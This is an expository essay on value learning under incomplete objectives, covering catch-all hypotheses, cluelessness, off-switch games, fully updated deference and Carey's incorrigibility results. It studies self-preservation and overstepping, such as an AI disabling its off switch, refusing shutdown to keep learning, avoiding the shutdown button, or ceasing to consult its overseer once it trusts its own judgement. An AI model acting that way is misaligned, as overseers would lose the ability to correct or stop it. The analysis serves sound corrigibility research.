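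The problem with equal weighting is that the robot's choice depends on how finely the designer divided the objectives already on the list, much as the flat likelihood depended on how the software sorted the pushes. If the designer had listed a third objective with the same values as B, such as keeping the cup clear of the keyboard, the route would average 8 and asking would average 8.33. Δ would be −0.33, and the robot would take the route again.

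### A stipulated value for surprise

Economists have studied people who know that their list of possibilities may be incomplete, which they call awareness of unawareness. Karni and Vierø's *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014), the working version of their 2017 article, assigns the unknown its own utility.

Karni and Vierø start from the acts a person can choose and the consequences the person knows about, and add one more consequence, $x$, meaning "none of the above". A state of the world assigns one consequence to each act. With two acts and two known consequences there are nine states, four of which do not include $x$. Karni and Vierø prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy a set of consistency axioms chooses as if they gave each state a probability and each consequence, including $x$, a utility, and maximized expected utility. The utility of $x$ is high if the person is excited about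 the unknown and low if they fear it.

They infer these attitudes from bets, so people must be able to settle every bet. Nobody can deliver "something never seen before" in a state where nothing new appears, so the theory lets a bet promise the new consequence, whatever it is, only in states where one appears.

In their example, a traveller in Spain can sail to India by the familiar route around Africa, where the ship either arrives safely or sinks, or sail west, which might also lead to something unknown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ship arrives safely 70% of the time on the familiar route, while on the western route it arrives safely 50% of the time, sinks 20% of the time and reaches the unknown 30% of the time. If arriving safely is worth 1 and sinking is worth 0, sailing west is better only if the traveller values the unknown above two thirds.

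The theorem shows that one number can represent a person's attitude to the unknown, but it doesn't show which number is right. A traveller's choices between voyages reveal their attitude, whereas a robot has no such attitude until its designer enters a number.

Karni and Vierø's theory treats the unknown as a consequence, so applying it to a value learner also requires a translation. The coffee robot can foresee quite well that its detour will deliver the cup a little late, at the usual height, but it doesn't know how much the person will mind. If C is true, the same ignorance applies to both the route and the pause, so both lead to $x$ and get the same utility from it. The robot's utility for the unknown then cancels when the two are compared, whether the robot fears the unknown or is excited by it.

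*Lost in objective translation* (Vierø 2022) criticizes the earlier theory for treating all unknowns alike. People may expect pleasant surprises from AI in radiology and unpleasant ones from AI in warfare. Vierø's model lets a decision maker distinguish several kinds of unknown, such as "something good" and "something terrible", and expect different kinds from different actions. Someone deciding about a vaccine might allow for a wonderful side effect and a terrible one, neither ever seen before. With two known outcomes, healthy and sick, this person distinguishes sixteen states, but an outside observer can distinguish only nine. The observer can verify that an unforeseen effect occurred but not whether the person considers it good or bad.

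A value learner needs this flexibility, since Δ can be nonzero even though C is equally probable whatever the robot does. The drawback is that Vierø's model leaves the numbers entirely to the decision maker, so a designer can use it to represent either the belief that unstated wishes usually make asking better or the opposite belief.

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, take a different approach to separating actions. They study an agent that is unsure how its actions affect the world. In their basic model the agent always acts as if the truth were among the models it currently considers, even if it has had to abandon its beliefs several times before. To correct this, they add $v^*$, the agent's guess at the value of meeting evidence that none of its models can explain, and $\xi(a)$, the probability that action $a$ leads to such a surprise. In simplified form,

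$$V(a) = \xi(a)\,v^* + (1 - \xi(a)) \times (\text{ordinary expected value of } a).$$

One of their examples is a governor in colonial India who offers a bounty for dead cobras, which leads local people to breed cobras for the money. In the model, the governor expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but gets −5. Suppose he had allowed for surprises, valued a surprise at −5, and thought that only the bounty could cause one. Counting a single period, he would have dropped the plan if he had put the chance of a surprise above 25%.

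Since $v^*$ is the same number for all actions, it affects how they compare only if they differ in their chance of causing a surprise. If the robot assigns both actions a 0.48 chance of surprise, the $v^*$ terms cancel again, and the route's value is higher by 0.29 whatever $v^*$ is. If it assigns 0.48 to the route and only 0.10 to asking, the route's value is higher only when $v^*$ is above about 8.0.

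The residual credence cannot serve as $\xi(a)$, because whether the person has an unlisted wish doesn't depend on what the robot does next. However, the chance of *affecting* an unlisted wish does depend on the action. An arm that swings a cup across a crowded desk disturbs more things that somebody may care about than an arm that holds still. The designer therefore has a reason to assign different values of $\xi$ to different actions, though the robot must then estimate how much each action changes things it has no features for. It could use a rough proxy, such as how many objects the arm passes or how far its path departs from ones that people have accepted before.

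Choosing $v^*$ carelessly can also do harm. If the designer sets it at 9.5, above the 9.33 that the robot expects from its best known option, the robot will value any action more as the action's chance of a surprise rises. Halpern and colleagues intend this for agents that should explore when the known options are poor, but it would be a bad property in an arm carrying hot coffee past people.

### Sets of values and suspended judgement

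A designer who finds any single value of Δ arbitrary can keep a range of values instead. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) develops this idea for people who try to choose whatever has the best consequences for everyone, including in the distant future. The decision maker lists the known hypotheses, adds the catch-all, and breaks each into more specific scenarios with definite values. Many ways of weighting the scenarios seem reasonable, so the decision maker keeps them all, and each strategy's expected value varies with the weighting. One strategy is better than another, or dominates it, only if it has the higher expected value under every weighting. If neither dominates and their expected values are not equal under every weighting, they are incomparable.

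For the coffee robot, suppose any Δ between −3 and 3 seems defensible. The route's advantage over asking then ranges from −1.14 to 1.72, so neither action dominates. If the designer could rule out every Δ below −0.5, the advantage would be at least 0.05 and the route would dominate.

Under this method, unlike the earlier ones, the size of the residual credence matters even when nobody knows the sign of Δ. With the range from −3 to 3, the route dominates if the residual credence is below about 16%, and above that the robot has no ranking. The catch-all determines when the robot's preference for the route stops being robust, but it never makes the robot ask. The robot still has to act when the two options are incomparable, so the designer has to choose a rule for that case, such as a worst-case rule.

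DiGiovanni's case against assuming equal values under the catch-all begins with a campaign for the welfare of digital minds. Suppose an altruist assumes that the unknown considerations favour campaigning and not campaigning equally. The altruist then learns of a new risk, that public sympathy for AI systems might make it easier for misaligned ones to take power. This consideration moves from the catch-all to the list of known considerations, but discovering it is also evidence about what remains. There may be more risks of the same kind, or the worst may already have been found. To update properly, the altruist would need to know how likely people are to think of each consideration, given which considerations exist, and there is no principled way to estimate that. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026), which summarises the argument and responses to it, concludes that the symmetry breaks when someone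 becomes aware of a new possibility, and that not knowing the net direction of the unknown effects is no reason to treat them as exactly balanced.

The argument from discovery shows that equal values cannot be a permanent policy, but not that they are wrong today. A forecaster can correctly give a fair coin a one-half probability of landing heads, then abandon that probability after seeing the toss. Similarly, Δ could have an expected value of zero today and a different one after the next discovery. The case against equal values today rests on the other point, that a value of exactly zero is as arbitrary as any nearby number.

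However, the robot takes the route for any Δ above −0.61, so the designer has to defend only that bound, not a value of exactly zero. DiGiovanni's objection applies when the range of defensible values crosses this threshold, as a range from −3 to 3 does.

He objects that extrapolation relies on a biased sample of considerations, the ones people know about. People who like taking action may think of reasons their projects will succeed, while overly cautious people may focus on reasons those projects will fail. Personal interests, chance conversations and the habits of a community also influence which ideas come up. The overall direction of these biases is unclear, so the altruist cannot correct for them. Dividing the possibilities into finer categories doesn't help, because each category still has unspecified details and so needs a small catch-all of its own.

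A designer's list of objectives is also a biased sample, but the bias is easier to describe. The list favours things sensors can measure, such as distances, angles and path lengths, over things like tact or the irritation of a noisy motor. This bias could raise or lower Δ, depending on whether the robot's actions tend to make things worse in ways the sensors don't measure.

DiGiovanni applies his model to research on AI control, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems even if their goals are wrong. He guesses that this research could change the chance that rogue AI permanently shapes the future by −2 to +1 percentage points, the chance that benevolent humans do so by −0.5 to +1, and the chance of everything outside his three named futures by −2.1 to +2.6. He admits that he invented these figures, but argues that nothing justifies narrower ranges. Because the research could be better or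 worse than inaction depending on which values within the ranges are used, he concludes that we should suspend judgement about which strategy has the better consequences overall.

This conclusion depends on how wide the ranges are. DiGiovanni quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who don't think any reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which work on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. He replies that they underestimate how often such work could backfire. People have not agreed on a method for deciding how wide a reasonable range is, so the dispute about single numbers becomes a dispute about the limits of the range.

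### The replies of 2026

The 2026 summary restates the argument in three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, a person needs reason to expect that an idealized version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If the person's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, they have no such reason.
3. Our understanding is that coarse for any pair of actions.

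Some critics reject the first premise, arguing that a good rule of thumb can justify a choice without any estimate of its total consequences. DiGiovanni answers that we still need a reason to think the rule tracks those consequences. Others object to the third premise on the grounds that everyday decisions also involve unknown possibilities, yet nobody thinks we should suspend judgement about them. He replies that our understanding is too coarse when the comparison between options depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, and that this is mostly not the case for everyday decisions.

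In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a short story from a competition for critiques of the argument, each station is a decision slightly murkier than the last, and passengers try to get off before their preferences become arbitrary. At the first station, someone can avoid pressing a button that is certain to make humanity extinct. Later stations involve stopping a superintelligent AI that wants to wipe out humanity, then a coalition of bioengineers with the same aim, and eventually persuading the US government to take nuclear risks more seriously. The possibility that the action will backfire matters more at each station. Stopping an attack could do harm if humanity would have survived it and become more careful, much as suppressing small forest fires can make later ones worse. The guide gets off before any realistic station and admits that she doesn't know exactly where the border is.

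The story acknowledges that it doesn't refute DiGiovanni, but it shows that his third premise must be limited in scope. If some comparisons are clear, he has to explain why no realistic one is. In the comments, a reader objected that the first case is clear only because it specifies the consequences in advance. A button merely labeled "guaranteed catastrophe", with no assurance that the label was true, would leave the chooser as unsure as before. The objection seems right, and it also applies to designers, because simulated tests in which the missing objective is known will make the catch-all look easier to value than it is in practice.

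Another response, called bracketing, is to set aside the effects one cannot compare and decide on the rest. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) examines two versions that Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé proposed in 2025. The bottom-up version leaves out every individual for whom it is indeterminate which action is better, and adds up the effects on everyone else. The top-down version looks for the largest groups of individuals for whom the comparison is determinate. If a robot serves only one person, leaving out that person leaves nothing to compare. The designer could instead leave out the catch-all and keep A and B. But the robot would then choose as if there were no catch-all, so bracketing by objective brings back the cancellation.

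### An AI with people to consult

DiGiovanni's argument applies differently to a coffee robot than to an altruist comparing effects across the whole future, because the robot works beside the person whose wishes it is trying to satisfy, while the altruist cannot check the answer with anyone. The argument's third premise differs most between the two cases.

Here too, the catch-all doesn't determine its own contents. The robot can't infer from "neither A nor B" whether the detour or the question is better, and a designer is no more justified than an altruist in assuming that the unknowns cancel out. The argument about biased samples also applies, since designers think of some kinds of concern more readily than others.

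These points do not automatically justify suspending judgement here. DiGiovanni allows that people can trust their comparisons where they understand what drives the results and have a record of success in similar situations. A designer can get such a record for a desk robot, because people can report after a trip whether they would rather have been asked. This requires measuring Δ for past omissions and assuming that future ones will be similar.

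Suppose a designer picks fifty past trips at random, interviews the people involved, and finds that the robot's list lacked something relevant on twenty of them. On twelve of the twenty, people preferred that the robot carried on, by 1 point on the robot's scale. On the other eight, they would have preferred it to ask, by 4 points. The average Δ is (12 × 1 − 8 × 4) / 20 = −1, which is below the threshold of −0.61, so the robot should ask. With only twenty trips, the standard error of that average is about 0.55, so the evidence favours asking but is not conclusive.

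Random selection matters because interviewing only people who had pushed the arm would overrepresent trips that went badly and exaggerate the case for asking. This is a case of DiGiovanni's biased sample that the designer can correct, because the satisfied people are still in the office and can answer questions.

The method becomes less reliable as the AI moves away from situations where there is a record of how past omissions turned out. An assistant that reorganizes a company's supply contracts may affect thousands of people over several years. By the time anyone can report how an omission turned out, the assistant may have changed the circumstances that produced the record. This assistant falls somewhere between the desk robot and the altruist. A designer who uses figures from routine trips for its largest decisions is extrapolating in the way DiGiovanni criticizes.

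His first premise also needs rewriting. For altruists, the standard is the judgement of an idealized self who can see all the consequences, and nobody can consult that self. A value learner's standard is what the person wants, which the person can often tell it, though not always accurately. Two actions that the robot cannot compare may therefore become comparable after a few words from the person. The value of asking depends on what the person knows and how much trouble it is to ask.

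Suspending judgement also has different practical results for altruists and robots. DiGiovanni points out that altruists who accept his conclusion still have other values to guide them, such as honesty and compassion. A robot with no ranking falls back on whatever its designer provided. If the fallback is to stand still, that is also a choice with consequences, because the coffee goes cold and the person may need the arm out of the way.

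### Whether unlisted concerns tend to suffer

In the interview example, the designer learned the sign of Δ from records. Theory may also give a reason to expect Δ to be negative. An AI that works hard for the things on its list needs time, money, space or attention, and may take them from things that aren't on it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about when this must happen.

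In their model the world has $L$ attributes that a person cares about, and the robot's objective mentions only some of them. The robot changes the world step by step to increase its own objective. The theorem rests on these conditions:

- The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute, so more of anything on the full list is better.
- The attributes draw on a shared, limited capacity. A continuous cost that rises with every attribute has to stay within a fixed limit, so raising one attribute far enough eventually requires lowering another.
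- The robot's objective never changes, rises with every attribute it mentions, and leaves out at least one. The robot also pushes this objective as high as it will go.
- For every level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or worse.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

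A first, simpler result is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum there. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute and use the freed capacity to raise a listed one, so the state would not be final. The main theorem is that if the compactness condition holds, then for any level of utility, however low, the robot will eventually push the person's utility to that level or below, provided the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. The converse also holds. If compactness fails, there is some incomplete objective and some way of optimizing it that doesn't lead to this result.

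Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give three conditions that together guarantee compactness. First, the utility gained per unit of capacity spent on an attribute must never rise as the attribute grows, and must tend to zero. Second, utility and cost must each be a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. Third, the cost of a further unit of any attribute must stay above some positive amount. The first condition is believable because diminishing returns are common in human affairs. The second is less believable because people often value things in combination, such as a quiet room with good light.

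Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the person's utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Only revenue and engagement quality go into the system's objective. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. As an invented illustration, suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none can fall below zero. As the system shifts capacity towards its objective, utility rises from 16 to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero.

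The first half of that process helped everyone. The minimum values of the omitted attributes also matter. In this example they could fall only to zero, so the loss was small. Had the system started with diversity at 10 and everything else at zero, pushing the incomplete objective to its limit would have raised utility from 10 to 14.1. The theorem guarantees severe harm only where an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

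The result is useful for the catch-all because it applies without anyone naming the omitted attributes. It gives a reason to think that, under C, an extreme plan for the represented objectives is worse than a moderate one. Symmetry sets that difference to zero, and extrapolation makes it depend on how the designer weighted and divided the listed objectives. The theorem also partly answers the charge of arbitrariness, since a designer who sets Δ below zero for extreme plans can cite the competition for capacity as a reason.

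But the reason doesn't apply to every choice. The coffee robot can lower the cup without lengthening its path or moving the cup closer to the laptop, so a wish for a low cup doesn't compete with A or B, and the theorem gives neither a positive nor a negative sign for it. A wish for slow movement does compete with arriving early. The designer doesn't know which unlisted wish the person has, so can only judge how often unlisted wishes compete with listed ones. A single trip along a desk is also far from the limit at which the theorem applies, and may fall early in the process, when pursuing an incomplete objective still helps.

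Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify two cases in which optimizing an incomplete objective helps the person. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain in its objective is a real gain for the person, provided the objective scores the listed attributes as the person would. If it cannot, small changes still help if the objective covers the attributes that currently matter most per unit of capacity and the robot lowers an omitted attribute only as far as it must to raise a listed one. A person who revises the objective often enough can then make a series of such gains. Because the robot doesn't know what the omitted attributes are, holding them constant is difficult, as is valuing them.

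A designer could combine these results by letting Δ depend on how far a plan departs from the current state. For a familiar trip at the usual speed, Δ would be close to zero and the robot would take B's route. For a plan that diverts a large share of a shared resource to the listed objectives, Δ would be clearly negative. With a residual credence of 0.48, the robot prefers to ask once Δ falls to −0.61, so even a rough estimate of Δ could be enough to choose between acting and asking.

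## Deferring to people when the objective may be missing

Whether the coffee robot should ask the person depended on Δ, the gap in value between acting and asking if the catch-all is true. The calculations treated asking as one more action with a fixed value. But asking helps because the person may stop a plan they would dislike, and the designer can learn something about Δ from this alone. Deference means leaving a decision to a person rather than acting on the agent's own estimate. Its value depends on how widely the plan's possible payoffs vary.

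### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed deference as a game between a person and a robot. The robot has a plan that is worth $U$ to the person. The person knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can do one of three things:

- carry out the plan without giving the person a chance to stop it, which is worth $U$
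- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- announce the plan and wait, after which the person either allows it (worth $U$) or switches the robot off (worth 0)

The option to carry out the plan directly includes every way of bypassing the person, such as disabling the off switch. The game addresses Russell's worry that a robot will resist shutdown even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because it cannot finish its task once it is off.

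Suppose the person is rational and allows the plan exactly when $U$ is positive. A robot that waits then gets $U$ when the plan is good and 0 when it is bad, which is the larger of $U$ and 0. That number is never below $U$ and never below 0, so its average cannot be below the average of either:

$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],\,0).$$

Waiting is therefore at least as good as acting and at least as good as switching off. If $E[U]$ is positive, the robot would otherwise act, and the veto saves it the average loss from bad plans. If $E[U]$ is negative, the robot would otherwise switch off, and the person's permission brings it the average benefit of good ones. The gain from waiting is the smaller of these amounts:

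$$G = \min\{\,E[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; E[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\}.$$

$G$ is above zero whenever the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad, even if it is 99% sure the plan is good.

The robot gains from waiting only because the person's decision carries information about $U$. If the switch were triggered at random, letting the plan through with probability $p$, waiting would be worth $p\,E[U]$, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. A robot that is certain of $U$ also gains nothing from waiting. If it also expects the person to make mistakes, then by its own estimate it does better to bypass the person.

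### A spread of payoffs is enough

The formula for $G$ does not depend on why a plan is good or bad. A robot can therefore apply it to the catch-all without knowing what the person wants, if the designer supplies a range of payoffs with probabilities. Suppose that under the catch-all the robot's plan is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Waiting for a person who never errs is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the person stops the plan whenever it is worth −20, so the gain from waiting is 6.

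If the designer had entered only the average value of the plan under the catch-all, 1, waiting would have had no advantage. The person would always allow a plan worth exactly 1, so waiting would also be worth 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent can normally replace a distribution over reward functions with its average and behave exactly the same. The replacement is safe only if the agent cannot learn more about its reward, and here it can learn from whether the person switches it off.

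The designer still needs payoffs, and the interviews with people after past trips are the obvious source. People now have to say only how good or bad the trips turned out, not what the omitted concerns were.

Suppose the plan is worth 8 if one of the represented objectives is correct, and let $r$ be the residual credence. Acting is then worth $8(1-r) + r$ and waiting is worth $8(1-r) + 7r$, so waiting is better by $6r$. If interrupting the person reduces the value by 0.5, the robot should ask when $r$ is above about 8%.

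### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the person judges wrongly with probability $e$, whichever kind of plan it is. If the catch-all is true, they allow a good plan with probability $1-e$ and a bad one with probability $e$, so waiting is worth

$$0.7 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.3 \times 20\,e = 7 - 13e.$$

This falls below 1, the value of acting, when $e$ exceeds 6/13, or about 46%, so a person only slightly more accurate than a coin toss would be worth consulting.

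That tolerance applies to a robot that is sure the catch-all is true. If a represented objective may be correct, a mistaken veto can also block a plan worth 8. Including those losses, deferring stops being worthwhile when the error rate reaches $6r/(8+5r)$.

| Residual credence | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|
| 100% | 46% |
| 48% | 28% |
| 10% | 7% |
| 1% | 0.7% |

So the probability on the catch-all determines how good a judge the person must be for the robot to defer, though it had no effect on a choice between equally valued actions. With 1% on the catch-all, the robot would override anyone who errs more than about seven times in a thousand.

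The kind of mistake a person makes also matters. If they approve every plan, waiting for their decision is worth exactly as much as acting without it, so consulting them only adds an interruption. Vetoing too readily does more harm because it rejects good plans, and these are the errors that push a confident robot towards bypassing the person.

People also tend to err less when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with the noisily rational person from earlier sections, who allows a plan worth $U$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta U})$, where a higher $\beta$ means a more reliable judge. (Their paper uses $\beta$ in the opposite sense.) With $\beta = 0.1$, the person allows the +10 plan 73% of the time and the −20 plan 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 4.4 under the catch-all, even though this person vetoes more than a quarter of the good plans.

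For a robot whose belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, they derive the gain from waiting as

$$G = \sigma^2 s - |\mu|\,P(\text{overruled}),$$

where $s$ is the average rate at which the person's chance of approval rises with the value of the plan. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if the person's decisions were random. Their example of a negative gain is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car is nearly certain what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis beyond bell curves to arbitrary beliefs.

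A designer could try to secure deference by exaggerating the spread under the catch-all, perhaps to ±1,000, but this can make the robot less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Inflating that uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but lowered the value it produced, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

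### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their game is limited because the person at the switch is the robot's only source of information about $U$. With another source, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute bases an objection on this, known as the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that considers it equally likely that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and a horrified programmer runs for the off switch. The AI rules out blue paperclips, which leaves two possibilities. If it picks one, or makes half of each, it expects to achieve half of the available value. If people would achieve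 more than half of that value on their own, the AI prefers to let them switch it off. Up to this point, the example matches the off-switch game.

But the AI can also refuse to be stopped, keep studying people until it knows which theory is right, and then act on it. It expects this to achieve nearly all the possible value, so it prefers this to shutdown. The AI may learn perfectly that people like red and then cover the universe in red paperclips, because no theory on its list includes people's desire not to be turned into paperclips.

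The coffee robot can reach the same point. Suppose its person errs 5% of the time and each question lowers the payoff by 0.5, so that under the catch-all deferring is worth 7 − 0.65 − 0.5 = 5.85. After months of the person's verdicts, the robot can tell good plans from bad with an 8% error rate. Acting on its own judgement is then worth 7 − 1.04 = 5.96, so it stops asking, although it is still a worse judge than the person. If the 8% is accurate, stopping is a reasonable way to save everyone's time. If the robot has misjudged its own accuracy, no one is reviewing its plans to catch the mistake.

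Giving the robot uncertainty that no observation can resolve also fails to keep it deferring. If nothing, including the person's verdict, could ever distinguish the +10 case from the −20 case, the robot would average them, get 1, and act. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah argues more generally that an AI that had updated on all possible information would take the expectation over its remaining utility functions and maximize the resulting function, with all the problems of a fixed objective. He adds that most researchers do not regard uncertainty as the solution to those problems, though it may help in other ways.

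Yudkowsky also argues that the problem starts long before the AI finishes learning. An AI that can foresee having gathered all the worthwhile evidence has a reason to protect itself now, so that it is still running at that point.

### Whether a missing objective escapes the objection

The objection assumes that the AI can learn the objective by watching people, which a robot with no feature for height cannot do. Suppose the person would accept the robot's plan on 70% of trips, depending only on the height of the cup, and nothing the robot measures varies with height. After a thousand verdicts, the robot still cannot predict which trips the person would accept. Its best policy alone is to act every time, which is worth 1, while a faultless veto is still worth 7.

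The averaging argument does not apply to this robot either. Its uncertainty about the objective is permanent, but its uncertainty about today's plan ends as soon as the person answers. So an objective the robot cannot state can support lasting deference in cases where one it can state would not. This seems to be an advantage of the catch-all, but it depends on demanding conditions.

One assumption is that the robot has no other way to predict people's verdicts. Most robots record more than the features in their list of objectives. If the cup travels high whenever the arm starts from the top shelf, a robot that logs its starting position can learn that people object to trips from the top shelf. It will then stop asking about other trips, even though it has never represented height. This stops working if someone rearranges the shelves so that the starting position no longer predicts the cup's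 height.

The robot also keeps deferring only if the catch-all retains enough probability as evidence comes in. A flat catch-all that started at 10% fell to about 2% after three pushes that B predicted well, and at 2% the robot defers only to a person who errs less than about 1.5% of the time. If a represented objective happens to fit what the person does, the robot becomes confident in it and stops deferring, for the reason Yudkowsky gives, even though the true objective is still missing.

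Finally, the robot has to believe that the person's verdicts track the missing objective, and the designer specifies that belief in advance. Suppose the designer mistakenly put the worst case under the catch-all at −1 instead of −20. Acting would then seem worth 6.7 and deferring 7. If each question lowered the payoff by 0.5, the robot would never ask, so it would get no verdicts that might expose the mistake.

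Yudkowsky has suggested that a solution may need a broader space of possible true preferences, or an AI that expects its own reasoning about its goals to go wrong even after it has taken all the evidence into account. A catch-all seems to be a step towards the broader space, but it does not make the AI expect its own reasoning to go wrong. An AI with a catch-all allows that its list of objectives may be incomplete, but it still trusts its own estimates of the catch-all's probability and payoffs.

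### Russell's replies and the prior

Replying to Yudkowsky in the same Astral Codex Ten article, Russell wrote that an AI could become certain of a terrible objective only if its prior gave zero probability to every other one, for example because the prior contained only paperclips in three colours. An AI with a broad prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep learning. Even if the prior left out the true objective, he argued, it might include one so close that maximizing it gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far better than they would manage unaided.

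Yudkowsky answered that any rule anyone knows how to write will, after all the updating, settle on an objective far from human values, and maximizing that objective destroys what people care about. In his view, a perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needs to switch off, but not one that lets people switch it off. Astral Codex Ten concludes that Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of people that nothing can correct. Yudkowsky's argument holds if it could, and Russell's holds otherwise.

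Russell's 99.9% describes outcomes, so it assumes the point in dispute. By Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, an objective that looks nearly complete can still lead to a very bad outcome when an AI pursues it to the limit. A designer cannot tell how close the result will be to what people want from the number of things the objective lists.

Defenders of value learning have a more general reply. If the prior includes the true objective and the AI updates correctly, then when it concludes that switching it off would leave people worse off, it is right, and resisting serves them. If it is wrong, the fault lies in its prior or its reasoning, and the objection is really about bad priors. The reply is sound, but people want an off switch mainly because they expect the prior to be wrong, and a prior that omits the true objective is wrong from the start. Uncertainty may still help, since an AI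 with plenty left to learn keeps deferring, and researchers could use that time to improve the prior.

### A learner with a sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) worked out what happens when the AI's model is wrong. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the type of assistance game that the off-switch game comes from. At each step, a person recommends an action and the AI decides whether to follow the recommendation. A risky action is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on a parameter that only the person knows, and a safe action is worth 1. In 10% of cases, the programmers have typed a plus instead of a minus, so the AI believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the person recommends. This loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since no game can yield more than 2, the expected value is negative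 whatever policy the person follows.

Carey then added a shutdown order, available once the AI has started on the risky course, and tried several ways of making the AI obey it.

| Design | What the faulty AI does | Can the person come out ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides whether to obey | ignores the order | no |
| Obedience hard-coded | shuts down | yes, 0.9 on average |
| Hard-coded, but the AI can avoid the state with the button | avoids it | no |
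| Large reward for shutting down | shuts down, as does the sound AI | no, the game is worth 0 |
| Reward equal to what shutdown costs the AI | avoids the button if that earns it anything | only if avoiding the button has a cost |

The off-switch theorems do not protect the person here, because they assume the AI's probabilities over the reward parameter are correct. The faulty AI would need a hypothesis that its reward function is wrong, and it has none.

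A catch-all hypothesis can give a faulty AI a reason to defer. In Carey's game, suppose the AI gives 1% to the hypothesis that its reward function is wrong, that continuing is worth −50, and that a person would order a shutdown 99% of the time. If its reward function is right, it expects continuing to be worth 28, the average of 2 and 54, and the person would order a shutdown only by mistake, with a probability of, say, 0.5%. When the order comes, the probability of the catch-all rises from 1% to 67%. Continuing is now worth about −24, so the AI shuts down. It also has a reason not to avoid the button beforehand, unless avoiding it would earn more than about 0.36.

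If the residual credence is 0.1% instead, the order raises it only to about 17%, and the AI carries on. The result depends as much on the figures of −50 and 99% as on the prior. The example therefore assumes that the designer gets these figures right, even though somebody reversed a sign in the same program.

Carey's last case is closer to the coffee robot. Milli and colleagues had proposed that an AI follow the person's recommendations for a trial period and defer permanently if its model failed to predict them. Carey imagines an AI that represents a better action and a worse one as the same action. The person always chooses the better action, so the AI's predictions are all correct. It passes its own test and from then on performs the worse action. A robot without a feature for height could do the same with "carry the cup to the desk", since it would not distinguish carrying the cup low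 from carrying it high. The check cannot detect that the objective is missing something when the robot's descriptions of actions are missing it too.

Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be small, simple and ideally verified, and that it should override the rest of the system. The AI should also have no incentive to remove the mechanism, across a wide range of errors in the rest of its code, but Carey leaves open how to ensure this.

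*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an agent in this kind of assistance game will shut down when people need it to. The agent must be able to work out the person's hidden values from what it observes, control whether it shuts down, and know everything the person has observed. The person must also never request an unneeded shutdown. These conditions are sufficient, so an agent that fails one might still obey. A learner whose hypothesis space lacks the true objective fails the first condition by definition. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) similarly argues from philosophy that an AI might not value learning, and that one that does might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences.

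### Private information

In the original game, the person knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption and find that an AI with exactly the person's goals may do best not to defer, even to a perfectly rational person.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files, and only they know whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI has some code, and only the AI knows whether it is legacy code (written for 1.0) or modern code (written for 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

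| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks before running code, the person cannot tell whether the code is legacy or modern. Running it has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0, so the person refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so the person accepts. The average payoff of always asking is therefore 1. The AI and the person do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, because the person then knows that any code the AI asks about is modern. This policy has an average payoff of 1.75, the highest possible.

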